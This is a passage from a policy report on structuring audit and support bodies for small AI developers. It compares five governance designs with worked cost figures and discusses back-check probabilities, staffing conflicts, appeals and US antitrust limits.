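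### If the verifier also trained its clients

Fathom's plan gives an IVO a reason to make its clients safer, because it could lose its licence if their products cause harm. Suppose an IVO has 50 clients, each with a 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 64%, and training that halved each client's risk would lower it to about 39%. The IVO could also protect itself by failing its riskiest clients, but then it would lose their fees, whereas training them would reduce the risk and keep the fees.

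The incentive would be much weaker if accidents took years to appear or nobody traced them to the IVO. Training would then matter mostly as a second source of income, and the IVO would again be tempted to keep good customers happy and make its courses look effective.

Training could make clients less likely to leave, since they would already know their IVO's methods and would have to learn new ones if they switched. That would discourage developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but only if they had started with a strict one. Training could also spread mistakes. If the IVO taught all 50 clients the same faulty way to test for data leaks, its own examiners would probably use that method too, and all 50 products could pass with the same flaw.

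## Five designs compared on one worked example

An IVO that trains its own clients is one way to combine support with examination. The possible designs differ mainly in who can dismiss the examiner and how much the examiner learns from the advisers.

In this invented example, forty small AI developers each pay $150,000 a year for shared safety services, or $6 million in all. Each developer has one audit a year, at $60,000. The audits cost $2.4 million in total, which leaves $3.6 million for support, or $90,000 per developer.

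Each of the body's 40 small members supplies 2.5% of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields typically treat an auditor's independence as threatened once one client supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. They doubt that those limits suit frontier AI, where an auditor has few possible clients, but this body would meet them easily. However, the limits don't cover pressure from the members as a group, who supply all the money and may also elect the board.

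A large sponsor would create a different problem. If a cloud-computing company added $1.5 million a year, it would supply 20% of the body's income without facing an audit itself. It might prefer lenient audits if it had invested in several members, or harsh ones if it competed with them.

In the table, a "referral" is an adviser's report that a developer has failed to fix a dangerous flaw.

| Design | Who hires and dismisses the examiner | Who pays the examiner | Files that pass from advisers to examiners | What outsiders can rely on | Main evidence for it |
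|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single team | A board that members elect | Members, through general fees | Everything | Very little; best for confidential reviews | INPO |
| Firewalled body | The chief executive, under the same board | Members, through general fees | Referrals and a list of safeguards the advisers designed | An audit by people who gave no advice but share an employer with those who did | The Joint Commission's firewall |
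| Two-arm federation | The audit arm's own board | Members, through a fixed share of fees | As for the firewalled body | An audit, if outsiders control the audit arm's board | Cooperative banks in Québec |
| Assigned auditors | An independent administrator | A common pool | As above, plus whatever the developer chooses to share | An audit by a firm that the developer can't choose or dismiss | The Gujarat trial |
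| Public services | A government agency | Taxpayers, perhaps with industry fees | Referrals only | An official finding, with legal powers behind it | OSHA's consultation service |

### One body, with or without a firewall

A single team would get the most work out of the $6 million. If an examiner who already knew a member's system could do the audit for $40,000, the body would save $800,000 a year and could spend it on support. But the examiner would be judging her own team's advice, and anything a developer told its adviser could end up in the audit. INPO accepts both problems and still has real influence over nuclear companies, but it has the backing of a regulator that can close their plants. California's AB 1405 would also bar the team from auditing legally required safeguards that it had designed. A single team could review members confidentially, but customers would have little reason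 to trust its certificates.

A firewall would protect candour and stop people from grading their own work, but the support and audit teams couldn't share experts. If the body had to hire three extra specialists at $200,000 each, it would spend a sixth of its support budget on them.

The chief executive would still run both sides, and would know that a member might not renew its $150,000 subscription after failing an audit. The body could reduce this pressure by appointing the head of examination for a fixed five-year term and letting only outside directors remove her. Even so, American health officials decided this year that firewalls alone were not enough for hospital accreditors.

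### A federation with two arms

In a two-arm federation, separate legal entities handle support and audit, each with its own board, staff and accounts. The federation's charter could send 40% of every fee, or $60,000, directly to the audit arm, so that nobody on the support side could threaten its budget. Members would elect the support board, while customers, insurers and outside experts would choose most of the audit board.

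Legal separation achieves little without that last step, because one side could still control the other, as the Joint Commission controlled its consulting affiliate. A duty to report to an outsider would also help. The Desjardins federation, for example, must give its inspection results to Québec's regulator.

Because the two arms would still share a name, both could lose members if the audit arm exposed a disaster at a developer that the support arm had trained. That risk would influence outside directors less than elected ones, but the audit arm would still depend on the 40 members for all its income.

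### Assigned auditors and a common pool

Under this design the shared body only gives support. It sends $2.4 million to a pool run by an independent administrator. The administrator keeps a list of qualified evaluators, picks at random from those with the right skills, and pays them a flat fee. A developer can object to an evaluator that has worked for a rival, but can't choose the replacement. Evaluators whose reports hold up in repeat tests get more work. The Gujarat trial, which tested similar changes as a package, gives this design the strongest evidence of the five.

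Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pool of this kind for the largest developers. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10–50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and could report attempted interference through a protected channel. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

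The same formula would raise far too little from small developers. If each of the 40 members spent $20 million a year on AI equipment, a generous estimate, each would owe $10,000, and the pool would hold $400,000, enough for six audits. A single large company that paid $10 million could cover all 40 audits four times over, but the members' biggest competitors would then be funding their examiners. Those companies might push for tests that only a big company could afford to prepare for. If the administrator took their money, it would have to deny them any say over tests or assignments.

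Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from TÜV, a group of German inspection organisations. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Unlike the proposed fund, that association stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a fault, because it also insured the boilers.

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers is worth exploring for the same reason. They also list regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of money. They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well each works.

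A pool also doesn't stop evaluators from selling advice on the side. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) points out that many auditors appointed by public bodies have conflicts of interest because they also do consulting work. An evaluator assigned to one of the 40 developers might be strict in the hope of selling it repairs. The administrator should therefore bar evaluators from selling anything to the developer they audit, both during the audit and for a year afterwards.

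Outside evaluators must learn each system from scratch, and the administrator needs staff. If these costs added $5,000 to every audit, the support budget would fall by $200,000. That seems a reasonable price for an auditor the members can't dismiss, provided they can't dismiss the administrator either. Insurers, customers or a public agency could appoint the administrator.

### Public advice and a public examiner

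In the last design, one public service advises small developers free of charge and another examines them. The American workplace safety system works roughly like this. Developers would save their $150,000 fees, and neither service would lose income by upsetting them. Both would depend on legislators for funding, who could cut a budget after an unpopular finding or to save money.

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where possible harms were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and checks were expensive. Private auditors did more where there were too many products for officials to examine, as with radio devices. The researchers described how governments have divided the work but didn't measure which arrangements caught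 more faults.

For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need sensitive information or deep access to a model, especially tests for national security risks. Private firms under public oversight could check management, security and whatever a tester can learn by using the model from outside. Among the 40 developers, a public examiner might test the two or three whose models could help someone make a pathogen, while assigned private auditors check the makers of CV-sorting software.

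Staffing would be the main obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, and they say public bodies use their resources less flexibly than private firms. A small developer could wait months for an official examination while its competitors released new models.

### What back-checks would add

Any of these designs could include back-checks. Repeating 4 of the 40 audits at full price would cost $240,000 and leave $84,000 per member for support in the basic budget. Suppose that 8 of the 40 reports are falsely clean, meaning that the developer passed despite a serious flaw, and that every back-check is accurate. The chance that all four back-checks miss those eight reports is:

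(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) ≈ 0.39

The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 61%. If the examiner did equally badly for three years, the chance would rise to about 94%. Ten back-checks a year would give a 92% chance in the first year but would cost $600,000.

Back-checks are much less useful against rare failures. If only two reports were falsely clean, four random checks would have a 19% chance of finding one. The body could add a few checks on examiners who pass unusually many developers, as long as it kept the random ones, which nobody can predict.

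A single missed flaw doesn't prove that an examiner was biased, since honest examiners miss flaws too. The second examiner also needs the same version of the model and the same access, or the two results may differ for reasons other than bias. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeat audits of this kind as a tool for a national body that oversees auditors and can revoke their credentials. Until such a body exists, someone other than the examiner's employer should choose the sample and publish the results.

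### Files and staff

Except in a single team, an adviser's notes should normally stay with the adviser. The main exception should be a referral modelled on OSHA's consultation service. A developer would have 30 days to repair a serious flaw and 24 hours to switch off a feature that could soon kill or badly injure someone. If it missed either deadline, the adviser would have to send the examiner a description of the flaw and the evidence needed to reproduce it, but nothing else from the file. Members would agree to this when they joined, so they would know what an adviser might have to disclose before they confided in one.

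Downloadable models need an earlier deadline because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. If a serious flaw hasn't been fixed, the adviser should refer it before the release.

Examiners also need a list of the safeguards that advisers designed, so that nobody judges their own work, but not access to the private conversations behind those safeguards. A developer that wants a quicker audit can choose to give examiners its old test results, which recovers some of the savings of a single team without making people afraid to talk to advisers.

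Waiting periods should depend on what a person did:

- Someone who taught a general course can examine the developers who attended straight away.
- Someone who designed a safeguard can't examine any model that still relies on it.
- Someone who gave other tailored advice waits 12 months before examining that developer.
- Someone who worked for a member waits 12 months before leading its audit.
- Nobody leads an audit of a company in which they hold shares.

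These rules could leave a small field short of experts. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee of the developer answer a narrow technical question for a lead auditor who has no such connection. They acknowledge that the lead might be in charge in name only while someone else does the work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Former employees of start-ups may also hold shares they can't easily sell. They could still help audit other members, though preferably not the start-up's direct competitors.

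### Appeals, published failures and expulsion

Examiners will sometimes fail a developer that has done nothing wrong. If 32 of the 40 members are sound and examiners wrongly fail 5% of those 32 each year, they will wrongly fail one or two companies a year. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft, add evidence and respond to the conclusions. The auditor would record the company's objections, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes without holding up the rest of the audit.

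Ten working days for corrections and a three-person panel with no ties to any member would probably be enough for a body of this size. The panel could order someone else to repeat a disputed test, but it shouldn't bargain over the wording of the report. A developer also shouldn't be able to ask for a different examiner next year, because developers could then use appeals to get rid of strict examiners.

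Customers need to know which developers failed an audit, but they don't need every detail. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the company's board, its senior managers and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. The public gets a standard summary of the scope, the level of confidence and the conclusions. The 40-member body could give a developer 30 days to repair a fault before publishing the failure, and then say whether the repair had worked. But it would have to warn users about an immediate danger at once. Each certificate should name the model version and lapse after a major change.

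The body should also list every audit that begins, including those a developer abandons. Otherwise a company could resign after seeing a harsh draft, and there would be no record of the audit. The body doesn't need to rank its members. Companies in the G7's reporting scheme strongly opposed ranking.

The grounds for expulsion should be lying to an examiner, refusing access, leaving a dangerous flaw unrepaired after the deadline, or punishing an employee who spoke to the examiner. Failing an audit shouldn't be one of them, because weak developers need support most. Outsiders should decide, since the other 39 members may include direct competitors. Expelling an ordinary member would cut the body's income by only 2.5%, but expelling one that had also given the extra $1.5 million would be much harder.

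### Antitrust limits

Shared training, joint tests and warnings about technical flaws carry fairly little antitrust risk in the United States compared with agreements to delay releases. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, keep making their own commercial decisions and limit the sensitive information they exchange. Advisers to the 40 members should therefore never pass on a member's prices, customer lists or launch plans.

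An audit body could also break the law through what it requires after a failed audit. Felstead discusses a "mutual auditor" who tests several companies' models. If one model fails, all the companies must pause. A court might treat this as an illegal agreement to limit output, because one company's failure would hold back the others' products. A failed audit should therefore restrict only the developer whose model failed. If the flaw came from an open model that ten members had adapted, the body could warn all ten and let each decide what to do.

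A federal law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives joint research some protection. Courts must weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harm to competition before condemning it, and the venture can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act covers joint testing and the exchange of research findings, but excludes agreements that restrict sales or divide markets. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls such protection partial.

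The collaboration guidelines that the antitrust agencies withdrew in 2024 included a simpler protection, a "safety zone" for competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less. Felstead (2026) thinks this would hardly have helped the frontier labs, but 40 small developers might well have qualified. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department have since asked for comments on possible new guidelines. Felstead notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the FTC's present chair, Andrew Ferguson, voted against withdrawing the old ones.

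Meanwhile, the body could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge the plan. The department relaunched its programme of "business review letters", which answer such questions, on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter also doesn't stop private lawsuits. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress.

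Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff want to go further and have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about dangers such as biological threats and loss of control over AI, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation. Ferguson is "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies would write the rules.

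Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though several wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

If hospitals began to require the body's certificate, the small developers who belong to it might write tests that favoured their own products or refuse to admit a promising newcomer. To prevent this, the body should publish its criteria and let any developer buy an audit for the same $60,000 without joining. An expelled member could still prove that its product was safe, and would find it harder to argue that its rivals had shut it out of the market.
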